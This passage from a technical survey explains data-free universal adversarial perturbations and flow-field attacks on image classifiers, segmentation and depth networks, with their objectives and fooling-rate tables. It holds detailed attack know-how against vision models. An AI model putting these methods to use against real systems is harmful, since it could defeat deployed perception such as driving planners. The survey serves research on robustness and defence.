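Data-free perturbations also depend less on the images a network was trained on. In the 2017 experiments, the team computed perturbations on networks trained on ImageNet and tested them on networks of the same design trained on Places-205, a collection of scene photographs. The fooling rate changed by 4 percentage points for VGG-16 and 6 for GoogLeNet, compared with 19 and 25 for perturbations from the original algorithm. This is probably because networks learn similar filters from both collections, while the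 decision boundaries that the original algorithm relies on depend more on the training labels and images.

All these rates depend on the experimental set-up. When Liu and colleagues reimplemented GD-UAP in 2023 under the conditions they used for TRM-UAP, it fooled VGG-16 on 90.0% of images, up from 63.1% with the range prior in 2018. On GoogLeNet the rate fell from 71.4% to 45.9%. Comparing methods within one set-up is therefore more reliable than comparing them across papers.

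Newer data-free methods fool networks on more images than GD-UAP does, but several still use its objective. Lee and colleagues' method maximises the same kind of activation norms, using input images derived from the perturbation itself. It fooled five networks on an average of 90.0% of images, compared with 70.9% for the reimplemented GD-UAP. *LymphNode* (2026) applies the GD-UAP objective to access control, using a perturbation that saturates a model's features to prevent unauthorised use. The task involves a single known model, so the perturbation doesn't need to transfer to others, and the method requires no training data.

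### Segmentation and depth estimation

Because the objective doesn't involve labels, it also works on networks that are not classifiers. Mopuri's team tested GD-UAP on semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a category to every pixel, and on depth estimation, in which it predicts how far away each part of a scene is. A segmentation map or a depth map has no single label that could change, so the team defined a generalised fooling rate:

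GFR(M) = ( R − M(ŷᵥ, ŷ) ) / R

M is a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to R, ŷ is the network's output for the clean image, and ŷᵥ is its output for the perturbed image. M normally compares an output with the correct answer, but here it compares the perturbed output with the clean one. For a classifier, M is the share of matching labels. If 30% of images keep their label, the generalised fooling rate is 70%, the same as the ordinary fooling rate.

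The generalised rate requires a measure with an upper limit, so it can't use an average error in predicted distance.

For segmentation, the team used mean intersection over union (mean IoU), which computes the overlap between two maps for each category, as for a detector's boxes, and averages the results. The table gives generalised fooling rates on 736 test images. The first two networks use FCN, an early segmentation design, and the other two use DeepLab, a later one.

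| Network | Random noise | No prior | Range prior | All training images | Images with less background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN, AlexNet | 14.29% | 80.15% | 86.57% | 85.96% | 89.61% |
| FCN, VGG-16 | 9.24% | 49.42% | 55.04% | 61.15% | 67.19% |
| DeepLab, VGG-16 | 10.66% | 55.90% | 58.96% | 44.82% | 66.68% |
| DeepLab, ResNet-101 | 8.8% | 37.06% | 35.6% | 58.62% | 56.61% |

Mopuri and colleagues state that the fooling rate rises steadily as the method receives more information about the training data, but their results contradict this. For the DeepLab network with VGG-16, replacing noise with all the training images lowered the rate from 59.0% to 44.8%.

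They attribute this to the background, which makes up 65.4% of the pixels in the training images. A perturbation computed on these images mainly disrupts background features, but the background is only one of the 21 categories in the average. The team then selected 2,833 images in which less than half of the pixels were background, and the rate rose to 66.7%. This smaller set gave the best results on three of the four networks.

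The perturbations also made the segmentations much worse. With the range prior, mean IoU against the correct maps fell from 46.2% to 10.4% on the AlexNet version of FCN, and from 74.9% to 58.7% on the ResNet-101 version of DeepLab. Random noise reduced the two scores by 0.5 and 1.5 points. An image-specific attack listed for comparison was much stronger. It reduced mean IoU on the VGG-16 version of FCN from 65.5% to 4.0%, while the best universal perturbation reduced it to 28.1%.

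For depth estimation, the team attacked two versions of Monodepth, a network that estimates depth from a single photograph. One measure of accuracy is the share of pixels whose predicted depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. On the ResNet-50 version, this share was 82.9% for clean images, 68.8% with a perturbation computed without a prior, and 46.0% with the range prior, which uses noise in place of photographs. A perturbation computed from 10,000 real images reduced it only to 70.8%, so both perturbations made without images were more effective by this measure.

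The squared relative error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes, leads to the opposite conclusion. It was 1.1 for clean images, 3.3 with the range prior and 10.3 with real images. Predicting the training set's average depth everywhere gives 4.8. The perturbation from real images affected fewer pixels but changed their depth much more, and it often made the network miss nearby objects and predict that those areas were far away. Which perturbation is stronger therefore depends on whether many moderate errors or a few very large ones matter more.

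### How data-free the methods are

An attacker using a data-free method doesn't need the network's training images, but does need its weights and often some additional information. The weights were learned from those images, so the method still uses information from the images indirectly.

The range prior requires the mean of the training images. This is a small amount of information, and users of a network often need it anyway, because many networks take input with the mean subtracted.

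GD-UAP also uses real photographs to decide which version of the perturbation to keep. Every 200 or 400 iterations, it measures the current perturbation's fooling rate on 1,000 photographs. When the rate stops improving, it ends the search and returns the best recent version. Mopuri's team took the photographs from a different dataset than the network's training images: Pascal VOC for ImageNet classifiers, ImageNet for segmentation networks, and Places-205 for depth networks. They consider it reasonable to assume that an attacker can obtain 1,000 unrelated images.

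The method computes no gradients from these photographs, so they can't have supplied the perturbation's pattern. Using them to choose the best of 50 saved versions, for example, would convey less than 6 bits of information. The selection may still raise the reported fooling rate, since the loss can keep falling after the fooling rate has peaked. The photographs are unrelated only in that they come from another collection, since Pascal VOC and ImageNet both contain many everyday objects, such as dogs and cars.

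Later methods have similar exceptions. Zhang and colleagues use "strictly data-free" to describe a computation that uses artificial images in place of all real photographs, even those from unrelated collections. Liu and colleagues also describe TRM-UAP as strictly data-free, but it uses a substitute dataset to check progress. Lee and colleagues used the ImageNet training set to choose their method's settings, such as the number of artificial samples and the strength of the transformations applied to them. An attacker without those images could reuse the published settings on the same networks, but would need another way to choose settings for a new network.

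## Artificial images as substitutes for training data

GD-UAP's noise images have the brightness range of a photograph but no edges, textures or objects. Later methods replace the noise with proxy images, which stand in for the training images and have more of this structure. With suitable proxy images, an attacker can also return to a loss that measures changes in the network's output instead of the strength of its activations.

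### Class impressions

In *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, Mopuri, Uppala and Babu (2018) obtain proxy images from the classifier itself. For a class c such as "squirrel monkey", they start with random pixel values between 0 and 255 and change them to maximise f_c(x), the score the network gives class c before it converts the scores into probabilities. Maximising the probability works less well, because the probability also rises when the scores of other classes fall. The resulting image, called a class impression, contains fragments of the object in several places and orientations, though it doesn't look like a photograph.

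At each step, the method slightly rotates, rescales, crops and recolours the image and adds noise, so that the impression doesn't depend on exact pixel positions. It stops when the network's probability for the class reaches a level chosen at random between 55% and 99%, which gives a mix of easy and difficult images. Different starting noise leads to different impressions, and the team made ten for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The total of 10,000 equals the number of photographs used in the 2016 experiment.

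They used these images to train a generator that turns ten random numbers into a perturbation with a max-norm of at most 10. For a class impression x that the network labels c, the generator minimises

Loss = −log( 1 − p_c(x + v) )

where p_c is the probability of the original label. The loss is 2.3 when this probability is 90% and 0.01 when it is 1%, so it levels off near zero once the perturbation has fooled the network. Its slope with respect to the score of class c equals p_c. An image that keeps its label at 90% therefore has 90 times the weight of one whose label has dropped to 1%. Plain cross-entropy does the reverse. A second term in the generator's loss rewards variety among its perturbations.

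Perturbations made with class impressions had an average white-box fooling rate of 77.0% on the six networks used to test GD-UAP. The average was 69.2% for GD-UAP with the range prior and 84.3% for the original algorithm with real photographs, so class impressions closed about half of the gap. The largest gain over GD-UAP was on ResNet-152, where the rate rose from 37.3% to 60.7%, but the original algorithm reached 84.0%.

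In black-box tests, the perturbations fooled the other five networks on an average of 56.1% of images, compared with 45.1% for GD-UAP and 52.3% for the original algorithm. When Mopuri's team trained one generator on CaffeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-152 together, its perturbations fooled the three remaining networks on 68.5% of images, compared with 52.4% to 61.5% for generators trained on CaffeNet, VGG-16 or ResNet-152 alone.

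The method changes both the images and the loss, so these figures don't show how much each change contributes. *Mining Data Impressions from Deep Models* (2021) later trained a similar generator on another kind of reconstructed image, for small networks that classify digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 pictures.

### Unrelated photographs

An attacker who lacks the training images can usually find other photographs. In their 2020 study of perturbations as features, Zhang and colleagues used such photographs to push every image towards one target class t. For each photograph x, they minimised

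Loss = max( f_best(x + v) − f_t(x + v), −κ )

where f_best is the highest score among the other classes. If "sea lion" is the target and scores 8 while the best other class scores 11, the loss is 3. It falls as the sea lion score rises, until "sea lion" leads by κ. After that the photograph has no further influence on the update, much as under Shafahi's cap. The method takes gradients only through the target's score, because lowering the scores of competing classes might add unwanted features to the perturbation. A run takes 1,000 updates with batches of 32.

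The choice of photographs made little difference. Averaged over eight target classes, perturbations computed from ImageNet photographs changed 77.7% of GoogLeNet's labels. The rate was 76.8% with COCO (everyday scenes for training object detectors), 76.7% with Pascal VOC and 76.4% with the scene collection Places365. With the original algorithm, the rate on the same network had fallen by about 51 percentage points when the training images came from a scene collection instead of ImageNet.

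The loss probably explains the difference. The original algorithm's steps depend on each photograph's label, while the targeted loss raises the target class's score for every photograph. The photographs only provide a varied background on which the target's features have to work. They still need some natural structure, because plain white images and Gaussian noise gave worse results.

The COCO perturbations changed an average of 86.1% of labels across AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. An untargeted version computed from ImageNet photographs changed 92.9%. Zhang's team used that version only with the original training images because its loss lowers the score of each photograph's true label, and a photograph from another collection may have no true label among ImageNet's classes.

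In black-box tests, the "sea lion" perturbations changed 52.1% of labels on average, but the target label transferred only between the two VGG networks. VGG-16 labelled 44.5% of images "sea lion" under the VGG-19 perturbation, and VGG-19 labelled 13.7% that way under the VGG-16 perturbation. For every other pair, the rate was below 2%.

### Jigsaw images and the cosine loss

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues removed the need for both labels and real photographs. Their loss compares the complete list of class scores before and after the attack:

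Loss = f(x) · f(x + v) / ( ‖f(x)‖ ‖f(x + v)‖ )

This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Suppose a network with three classes gives a clean image the scores (6, 2, 1). If a perturbation halves every score, the cosine stays at 1 and the label doesn't change. If the scores become (1, 2, 6), the cosine falls to 0.39 and the label changes to the third class. Because the cosine can't fall below −1, no single image can dominate the average. The image doesn't have to belong to any class, so it can be artificial.

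The team wanted artificial images that, like photographs, are smooth within small areas and combine coarse and fine patterns. They used jigsaw images, which are patchworks of smooth regions whose pattern is coarser in some images and finer in others. A computer can generate these images as needed, and the 1,000 updates take about a minute on one graphics processor.

The table gives white-box fooling rates for perturbations computed with this loss from different images, with a max-norm bound of 10. The average covers the same five networks as before.

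| Images | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 | Average of five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 40.3% | 47.2% | 61.4% |
| Flat images | 39.9% | 29.9% | 62.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 48.7% | 49.9% | 67.9% |
| Jigsaw, fixed frequency | 78.6% | 62.9% | 79.4% |
| Jigsaw, variable frequency | 87.6% | 65.4% | 84.1% |
| ImageNet photographs | 90.5% | 90.2% | 94.2% |

Since the loss is the same in every row, the differences come from the images. Jigsaw images recover about 60% of the advantage that photographs have over Gaussian noise. On GoogLeNet they recover 93% of it, but on ResNet-152 only 38%. Evidently, smooth regions with edges between them work almost as well as photographs on GoogLeNet, while ResNet-152 responds to something in photographs that jigsaw images lack.

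Zhang's team fooled VGG-16 and VGG-19 more often with perturbations made from 32 real photographs than with ones made from jigsaw images. The photographs, which they rotated, cropped and flipped for variety, gave a fooling rate of 93.5% on both networks, while the jigsaw images gave 89.5% on VGG-16 and 86.8% on VGG-19.

The jigsaw perturbation for VGG-16 transferred well to VGG-19, with a fooling rate of 76.8%, but less well to GoogLeNet (49.0%), ResNet-50 (44.1%) and ResNet-152 (38.4%). Randomly resizing the perturbation while computing it raised the last three rates by 5 to 8 points and lowered the rate on VGG-16 by 3 points.

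### A ratio of activations and a curriculum

TRM-UAP, the 2023 method that leaves out some of the deeper layers, combines jigsaw images with an activation objective. Liu and colleagues split the output of each convolution layer i into its positive sums Cᵢ⁺ and negative sums Cᵢ⁻, and maximise

Σ log ‖Cᵢ⁺(d + v)‖₂ − α Σ log ‖Cᵢ⁻(d + v)‖₂

where d is an artificial image. The first sum runs over the first p layers and the second over the first q. With α = 1 and p = q, this is the logarithm of the ratio of positive to negative activations, multiplied over the layers. Without the second sum, and with every layer in the first, it reduces to GD-UAP's objective.

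The team chose p, q and α separately for each network. For ResNet-152, the first sum covers 30% of the layers and the second 20%, with α = 1.5. For VGG-19, both sums cover 80%, with α = 0.5. An attacker would have to find suitable settings for each new network.

The artificial images are Gaussian noise and jigsaw images with slightly blurred edges. The team found that starting with complex patterns makes it hard for the computation to converge, so they start with simple images and gradually increase the spread of the noise and the frequency of the jigsaw pattern. Training on easy examples before difficult ones is called curriculum learning.

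TRM-UAP fooled the five networks on an average of 86.4% of images, compared with 84.1% for the cosine loss with jigsaw images. Most of this lead came from the VGG networks. On ResNet-152, TRM-UAP reached 67.5%, 2 points more than the cosine loss.

In black-box tests its average was 60.0%. Individual transfer rates are harder to use because two papers differ on which network each perturbation was computed on and which it was tested on, though this does not affect the average. For example, Liu and colleagues attribute a rate of 27.3% to a perturbation computed on ResNet-152 and tested on AlexNet, while Lee and colleagues attribute it to one computed on AlexNet and tested on ResNet-152.

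### Training images taken from the perturbation

Lee and colleagues noticed that different parts of a universal perturbation can look like different classes to a network. DenseNet-121 classified one of their perturbations as a safe, but classified regions cut from it as brain coral, a puck and a slot machine. The perturbation therefore already contains varied features, and their method uses it as a source of proxy images. Each update has four steps:

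1. Add random noise to the current perturbation v.
2. Cut ten random regions from the sum and enlarge each to the size of a full image. These are the samples xₙ.
3. Add v to each sample, then rotate the result by a few degrees, rescale it, or divide it into four blocks and shuffle them.
4. Change v to increase the network's activations on these samples, and clip it to a max-norm of 10.

The loss is GD-UAP's, with a weight wₙ for each sample:

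Loss = −Σ log( wₙ ‖lᵢ(T(xₙ + v))‖₂ ), summed over samples n and layers i

Here T is the transformation from the third step. The weight wₙ is the reciprocal of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's label probabilities for the sample with and without v. This divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. A sample with a divergence of 0.1 gets a weight of 10, and one with a divergence of 2 gets 0.5, so the samples that v affects least should count most.

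The published formula doesn't quite achieve this. The logarithm of wₙ‖lᵢ‖ is log wₙ + log ‖lᵢ‖, so the weight drops out of the gradient if the method treats it as a constant. But the weighting changed fooling rates in the team's experiments, which suggests their code differs from the formula.

The experiments also show that the effect of the transformations depends on the samples. Applying them to plain noise in GD-UAP and TRM-UAP lowered fooling rates, but applying them to samples taken from the perturbation raised the rates. Rotating or shuffling noise only produces more noise, whereas transforming a texture gives the network a new pattern to respond to.

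The next table compares the method with others on the same five networks, again with a bound of 10. The black-box column averages all 20 pairs in which the perturbation was made on one network and tested on another. Lee's team also ran AT-UAP with random noise in place of photographs. SGA, the gradient aggregation method, used ImageNet photographs.

| Method | ResNet-152, white-box | GoogLeNet, white-box | White-box average | Black-box average |
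|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD-UAP, 2023 reimplementation | 46.0% | 45.9% | 70.9% | – |
| Cosine loss, jigsaw images | 65.4% | 87.6% | 84.1% | – |
| TRM-UAP | 67.5% | 85.3% | 86.4% | 60.0% |
| AT-UAP, random noise | 73.2% | 82.6% | 88.0% | 59.3% |
| Lee and colleagues | 85.7% | 81.4% | 90.0% | 70.4% |
| SGA, ImageNet photographs | 94.0% | 92.1% | 95.9% | 63.9% |

In white-box tests, the best data-free average is 6 points below SGA's. The gap is 2 to 3 points on the VGG networks, 8 on ResNet-152 and 11 on GoogLeNet. AT-UAP's average with noise is higher than TRM-UAP's, which shows that a better procedure can partly make up for poor images.

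Lee and colleagues' method outperforms SGA by more than 6 points in black-box tests. This doesn't show that photographs are a disadvantage, because their method includes transformations that other researchers developed to improve transfer, and SGA doesn't use them. A fairer test would apply the same transformations to ImageNet photographs.

The method also outperforms TRM-UAP on newer convolutional networks. When perturbations were computed on each of ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, MobileNet-v3 and Inception-v3 and tested on the other three, the average black-box rate was 56.1%, compared with 45.0% for TRM-UAP.

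Lee's perturbations, made without photographs, fooled VGG-16 on 96.3% of images and VGG-19 on 94.7%. Zhang's team had reached 96.0% and 94.9% with the cosine loss and 64 photographs. On these two networks, the most elaborate data-free method does about as well as a simpler one that uses a few dozen photographs, which most attackers could find.

### Procedural noise

All these methods compute the perturbation from a network's weights. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and colleagues, 2018) makes its patterns without a network. It uses procedural noise, formulas that computer graphics artists use to draw textures such as marble or clouds. Comparing these patterns with optimised perturbations shows how much the optimisation adds.

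Perlin noise begins with a grid that has a random slope at each point. Interpolating between the slopes gives a smooth surface S, and adding finer copies gives it more detail. The team then computed

sin( 2πφ · S(x, y) )

at each pixel, which turns the surface into bands like the contour lines on a map. A larger φ gives more and thinner bands. The pattern has only four parameters: φ, the number of copies and the grid spacing in each direction. Their second pattern, Gabor noise, scatters many copies of a small striped patch across the image.

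The experiment tested 1,000 Gabor patterns and 1,000 Perlin patterns, with random parameters and a max-norm of at most 16, on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Inception v3 misclassified 22.3% of the clean photographs and about 27% of those with random noise. Its error rate was 49.1% with a typical Gabor pattern and 57.7% with a typical Perlin pattern. With the best Perlin pattern, the error rate was 73.2% on Inception v3, 86.7% on VGG-19 and 77.4% on ResNet-50.

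Searching for good parameters helped only a little. The team used 50 photographs and Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the results so far to decide what to try next. They found a Perlin pattern that gave an error rate of 71.4% on the 5,000 test photographs, but about 2% of the random patterns did at least as well.

These error rates include photographs that the network misclassified even without the perturbation, so they aren't fooling rates. Inception v3 still allows a rough comparison at the same budget of 16. Perturbations that Lee and colleagues computed on three other networks fooled it on 73.9% to 76.8% of images, and one computed on Inception v3 itself fooled it on 93.6%. The best Perlin pattern lowered the network's accuracy by 50.9 points, so the pattern's fooling rate was at least 50.9%. Optimisation clearly helps when the attacker has the network's weights,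 but its advantage in a black-box attack may be much smaller.

*On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2021) compares the two approaches more directly on VGG-19, at about the usual budget of 10. Its procedural pattern is Worley noise, which shades each pixel by its distance from the nearest of 100 random points. VGG-19's error rate was 56.0% with this pattern, 52.3% with the GD-UAP perturbation computed on VGG-19 without a prior, and 51.0% with the perturbation from *Fast Feature Fool*. Some GD-UAP figures appear twice in the paper for different perturbations, so one set may be a copying error. But on this evidence, the first data-free methods did no better than a texture drawn without knowledge of the network.

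The later methods do considerably better than Worley noise. Under that noise, VGG-19 still classified 44.0% of images correctly, and Co and colleagues found that it misclassifies about 29.4% of clean images. At least 14.6% of images were therefore classified correctly both with and without the noise, so its fooling rate was at most about 85%. On the same network, jigsaw images with the cosine loss reached a fooling rate of 86.8%, TRM-UAP 91.4% and Lee's method 94.7%.

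Optimised perturbations and procedural noise also share some features. Perlin noise often causes networks to classify images as "brain coral". When Zhang's team computed a perturbation for VGG-16 using the cosine loss and real photographs, VGG-16 classified 90.1% of the perturbed images as brain coral too. In a separate test with a much larger perturbation limit, about 25 brightness levels, the team added a plain checkerboard to photographs. The average accuracy of eight classifiers dropped to 25.3%, compared with 67.3% for a uniform noise pattern and 36.2% for image-specific perturbations from a substitute network that had the full training set. Repeated edges evidently cause much of the disruption to convolutional networks, and an attacker can draw them without an optimiser.

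### Use of real photographs

Procedural noise with random parameters is the strictest data-free attack, since it uses neither photographs nor the network's weights. Attacks that use class impressions or jigsaw images are the next strictest, because they need the weights but no real photographs. A perturbation computed from COCO photographs does not require the original training set, but it still requires real images.

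TRM-UAP and Lee's method fall between these cases because they make limited use of real photographs. In Lee's method, a temperature in the weighting step controls how evenly the network spreads its probabilities. Lee's team tuned it for each network, but using the same value for all five lowered the white-box average by only half a point. They also tuned the share of layers in the loss, from 55% for GoogLeNet to 100% for AlexNet, and the temperature test doesn't show how much a poor choice of that share would hurt the results.

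### Vision transformers

The largest remaining gap is on vision transformers. Lee and colleagues computed a perturbation on DeiT3, a transformer trained on ImageNet, and it fooled DeiT3 on only 9.5% of images. TRM-UAP fooled it on 6.7%. Random noise fools convolutional networks about as often. Lee and colleagues' DeiT3 perturbation was far more effective on the five older convolutional networks, which were not used to compute it, and fooled them on an average of 43.1% of images.

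Lee's team suggest that the methods fail because their designers had convolutional networks in mind. The team's result on ConvNeXt-B, which borrows much of its design from transformers but keeps the convolutions, supports this. Their perturbation fooled it on 86.6% of images, so a recent design alone doesn't protect a network. The perturbation computed on ConvNeXt-B fooled DeiT3 on only 13.9% of images.

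Huang's team used photographs to compute a universal perturbation that worked on transformer-based CLIP encoders, so transformers are not immune to all such perturbations. Attacks on transformers may need an objective that suits them, whether or not the attacker has data. Transfer between different architectures is also difficult with real images. *Off the Rails* (2026) computed universal perturbations from driving scenes for four neural networks that plan a car's route. The perturbations transferred partially between related planners and hardly at all between planners with different architectures.

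## Universal perturbations not bounded by a p-norm

Suppose a photograph has a sharp vertical edge, black on one side and white on the other, and the edge moves sideways by one pixel. Few people would notice, but a whole column of pixels changes by 255 brightness levels, more than 25 times the usual max-norm bound. In an image 224 pixels high, the change has a 2-norm of about 6,600, over three times the 2-norm bound of 2,000 used in the 2016 experiments.

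A p-norm bound rules out this change even though it is almost invisible. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) points out that a small p-norm distance is enough for two images to look alike, but is not necessary.

Attackers can abandon the p-norm bound in two ways. They can use a transformation, which moves pixels instead of adding to them, and limit how much it distorts the picture. Or they can use a patch, which replaces a small area of the picture with any pattern and is usually easy to see. For a patch, the limit applies to its area. In both cases, the attack is universal if one fixed change T satisfies

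P( k(T(x)) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn from μ

An ordinary UAP adds the same perturbation v to every image, so T(x) = x + v. A patch replaces part of every image with the same pixels. With a transformation, both the change and the resulting pixels depend on the image.

### Moving pixels with a flow field

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, attacked classifiers by moving pixels, using a separate flow field for each image. A flow field gives every pixel of the new image a displacement (Δu, Δv), and the pixel takes its value from the point in the original image at that displacement from its own position.

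Displacements are usually fractions of a pixel, so this point falls between four original pixels. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four:

new value = Σ x_q · (1 − |u − u_q|) · (1 − |v − v_q|)

Here (u, v) is the point and q runs over the four pixels around it. If the point lies 0.25 pixels to the right of one pixel and 0.5 pixels below it, that pixel and the one beneath it each have a weight of 0.375, and the two pixels to their right each have 0.125. A displacement of 0.1 pixels changes a pixel's value by 25.5 levels across a black and white edge, but has no effect in a plain sky, where neighbouring pixels are equal.

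The new value varies continuously with the displacement, so backpropagation can compute gradients for the flow field. Xiao's team minimised the sum of a loss that falls as the network's output moves towards a chosen wrong label and a penalty on differences between the displacements of neighbouring pixels. The penalty keeps the distortion smooth. The attack succeeded on 99.6% of images against one CIFAR-10 network and 98.8% against another.

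### One flow field for every image

GUAP, the generator that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, produces a single flow field f for all images, together with a single noise pattern δ. The altered image is

clip( F_f(x) + δ ), with pixel values from 0 to 1

where F_f moves the pixels of x according to f. The noise has an ordinary max-norm bound ε, but the flow field needs a limit of its own. The GUAP team based this limit on differences between neighbours. For each of the four directions (up, down, left and right), they compare every pixel's displacement with that of its neighbour in that direction, and take the root mean square of the differences over all n pixels. The largest of the four results is

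L(f) = max over directions j of √( (1/n) Σ ‖f_p − f_(p+j)‖² )

where f_p is the displacement of pixel p and f_(p+j) is that of its neighbour. L(f) must not exceed a budget τ.

The generator starts from a random input. An encoder processes it, and the result goes to two decoders. One decoder produces a raw flow field f₀ and the other produces raw noise δ₀. GUAP then rescales both to fit their budgets:

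f = τ · f₀ / L(f₀)

δ = ε · δ₀ / ‖δ₀‖∞

For example, if L(f₀) is 0.5 and τ is 0.1, every displacement shrinks to a fifth of its raw size. Rescaling also enlarges a raw output that is below its budget, so GUAP always uses both budgets in full. The 2020 paper omits the factors f₀ and δ₀ from the right side of these formulas, and the extended version, *Generalizing universal adversarial perturbations for deep neural networks* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023), restores them.

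The gradient of the scaled cross-entropy reaches both decoders during training, so the flow and the noise can adapt to each other. After training, the attacker keeps f and δ and no longer needs the generator.

### What the flow budget allows

L(f) is an average over the whole image, so even with τ = 0.1, a few large differences between neighbouring pixels can be offset by many small ones. L(f) also measures only differences, so it doesn't directly limit how far a pixel moves. The formula therefore doesn't support the GUAP papers' interpretation of τ = 0.1, that each pixel can move at most about 10% of its brightness to a neighbour.

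The table shows what the formula permits on a 224 by 224 image, ignoring effects at the border.

| Change to the image | L(f) | Largest displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of the whole image by 5 pixels | 0 | 5 pixels |
| Sideways stretch by 10% around the centre | 0.1 | about 11 pixels |
| Rotation by 5.7 degrees | 0.1 | about 16 pixels |
| One pixel displaced, all others fixed | 0.1 | about 16 pixels |
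| Right half shifted, left half fixed | 0.1 | 1.5 pixels |

A person would hardly notice the shift or the single displaced pixel, but might notice the tear down the middle of the image. All of these changes except the shift use the same budget. The 2023 paper describes flow fields with displacements of at most 1, which would exclude most of these changes, but the rescaling step doesn't enforce that limit.

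A uniform shift adds nothing to τ, but it can still affect a network. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) found that moving an image by one pixel can significantly change the representation of about 40% of test images in leading image encoders, including one version of CLIP. A representation can change without changing the label, so this figure is not a fooling rate. But a flow field could get some of its effect from a shift that τ doesn't measure.

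In preliminary tests, the GUAP team compared each pixel only with its four diagonal neighbours, which made the images look pixelated. A likely reason is that diagonal neighbours on a checkerboard are always the same colour. With a budget based only on diagonals, the flow field could shift all the "black" pixels together and leave the "white" ones in place without using any of the budget.

### Why a shared flow field is hard to find

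Additive noise that brightens a pixel in one photograph also brightens it in another, but a flow field may brighten it in one and darken it in the other. Suppose the loss on each of two photographs rises by 0.5 for every level by which a certain pixel brightens. In the first photograph, brightness rises from 100 at that pixel to 200 at its right neighbour, and in the second it falls from 200 to 100. A flow field that takes the pixel's value from 0.1 pixels further right adds 10 levels in the first photograph and subtracts 10 in the second, so the loss rises by 5 on the first and falls by 5 on the second.

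The slope of the loss with respect to the displacement is the product of two slopes:

(loss per brightness level) × (brightness levels per pixel of displacement)

This is 0.5 × 100 = 50 for the first photograph and 0.5 × (−100) = −50 for the second, so the average is zero. The pixel should change in the same way in both photographs, but a shared displacement can't do that. In a flat region the second factor is zero, so the photograph contributes nothing to the gradient there. In the GUAP experiments, the flow mostly changed the edges in images, as the formula predicts.

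The limit τ also makes the search harder. Clipping enforces a max-norm bound one value at a time, but τ can't be handled that way because each displacement enters the differences with all four neighbours. GUAP's rescaling meets the limit, but it does not generally give the nearest flow field that does.

Gradients may also work poorly for finding attacks that move pixels. Engstrom's team studied rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width or height. Three numbers describe each transformation, so the team could try all 775 combinations on a grid. Choosing the worst combination for each image reduced ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76% to 31%. Gradient steps found much weaker attacks because they got stuck at local peaks in the loss. For max-norm perturbations, by contrast, Mądry and his co-authors had found that gradient steps from different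 starting points reach similar losses.

A flow field for a 224 by 224 image contains 100,352 numbers, far too many for a grid search. If the loss over flow fields has many local peaks, GUAP could find fields much weaker than the strongest ones the budget allows.

### Fooling rates with and without the flow

The table gives fooling rates on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. An ε of 0.04 corresponds to about 10 brightness levels, and 0.03 to about 8. The last two rows come from the 2023 paper, which added the gradient method of Shafahi and colleagues and the cosine loss as strong noise-only methods for comparison.

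| Attack | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUAP, noise only, ε = 0.04 | 97.06% | 94.80% | 95.15% | 90.60% |
| GUAP, flow and noise, ε = 0.03 | 98.25% | 97.00% | 96.74% | 94.42% |
| GUAP, flow and noise, ε = 0.04 | 98.47% | 99.24% | 99.03% | 97.82% |
| Shafahi and colleagues, ε = 0.04 | 94.80% | 96.06% | 92.08% | 90.91% |
| Cosine loss, ε = 0.04 | 97.40% | 96.40% | 90.20% | 90.50% |

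At ε = 0.04, adding the flow raises the rate by 1.4 to 7.2 percentage points. The gain looks larger when measured by the share of images that keep their label, which falls from 5.2% to 0.8% on VGG-19 and from 9.4% to 2.2% on GoogLeNet. Without the flow, GUAP performs about as well as the other two methods, though slightly worse than both on VGG-19.

The flow adds less on CIFAR-10, where it raised the rate on VGG-19 from 84.25% to 89.59% and the rates on two other networks by about 1 point, to around 90%. According to the 2023 paper, each universal perturbation resembles at least one of the ten classes. A perturbation that pushes every image towards one of ten classes can't fool much more than 90% of them. A dominant label sets the same limit for CLIP encoders.

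All these results with flow also include noise. The team tested the flow alone, by setting ε to zero, but they show those results only as heat maps. In the accompanying text, they report that fooling rates rise with both τ and ε but give no rate for the flow alone. The published tables therefore show that a flow field strengthens a noise attack, but not that flow alone can fool a classifier on most images. Engstrom's team found a similar cumulative effect for image-specific attacks when they combined rotations and shifts with max-norm perturbations.

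A flow field also needs a random control, as ordinary UAPs do. Engstrom's team found that small random rotations and shifts can reduce accuracy by up to 30%, so some of a flow field's effect could come from distortion of any kind. The GUAP tables compare the flow field only with other universal attacks, not with a random flow field of the same τ.

The flow reduces the number of training photographs that GUAP needs. On GoogLeNet, the combined attack with ε = 0.03 did about as well with 1,000 photographs as noise alone with 4,000. With ε = 0.04, the combined attack reached a fooling rate of more than 95% using 1,000 photographs, one for each class.

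The 2023 paper also reports an attack on FCN-8s, a segmentation network, meant to make it produce the same chosen map for every street scene. With noise alone at ε = 0.04, 91.9% of pixels matched the chosen map, and adding the flow raised this to 93.5%. At ε = 0.08, the gain was only half a percentage point.

### Transfer of the combined attack

The next table shows how well GUAP's flow and noise, with ε = 0.03, transferred between networks. The table follows the 2023 paper. The 2020 paper printed the same figures, but its caption swapped the network used to compute the perturbation and the network under attack.

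| Computed on | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 98.25% | 93.95% | 34.75% | 41.59% |
| VGG-19 | 90.09% | 97.00% | 31.97% | 31.68% |
| ResNet-152 | 92.62% | 92.77% | 96.74% | 57.95% |
| GoogLeNet | 93.76% | 93.04% | 82.19% | 94.42% |

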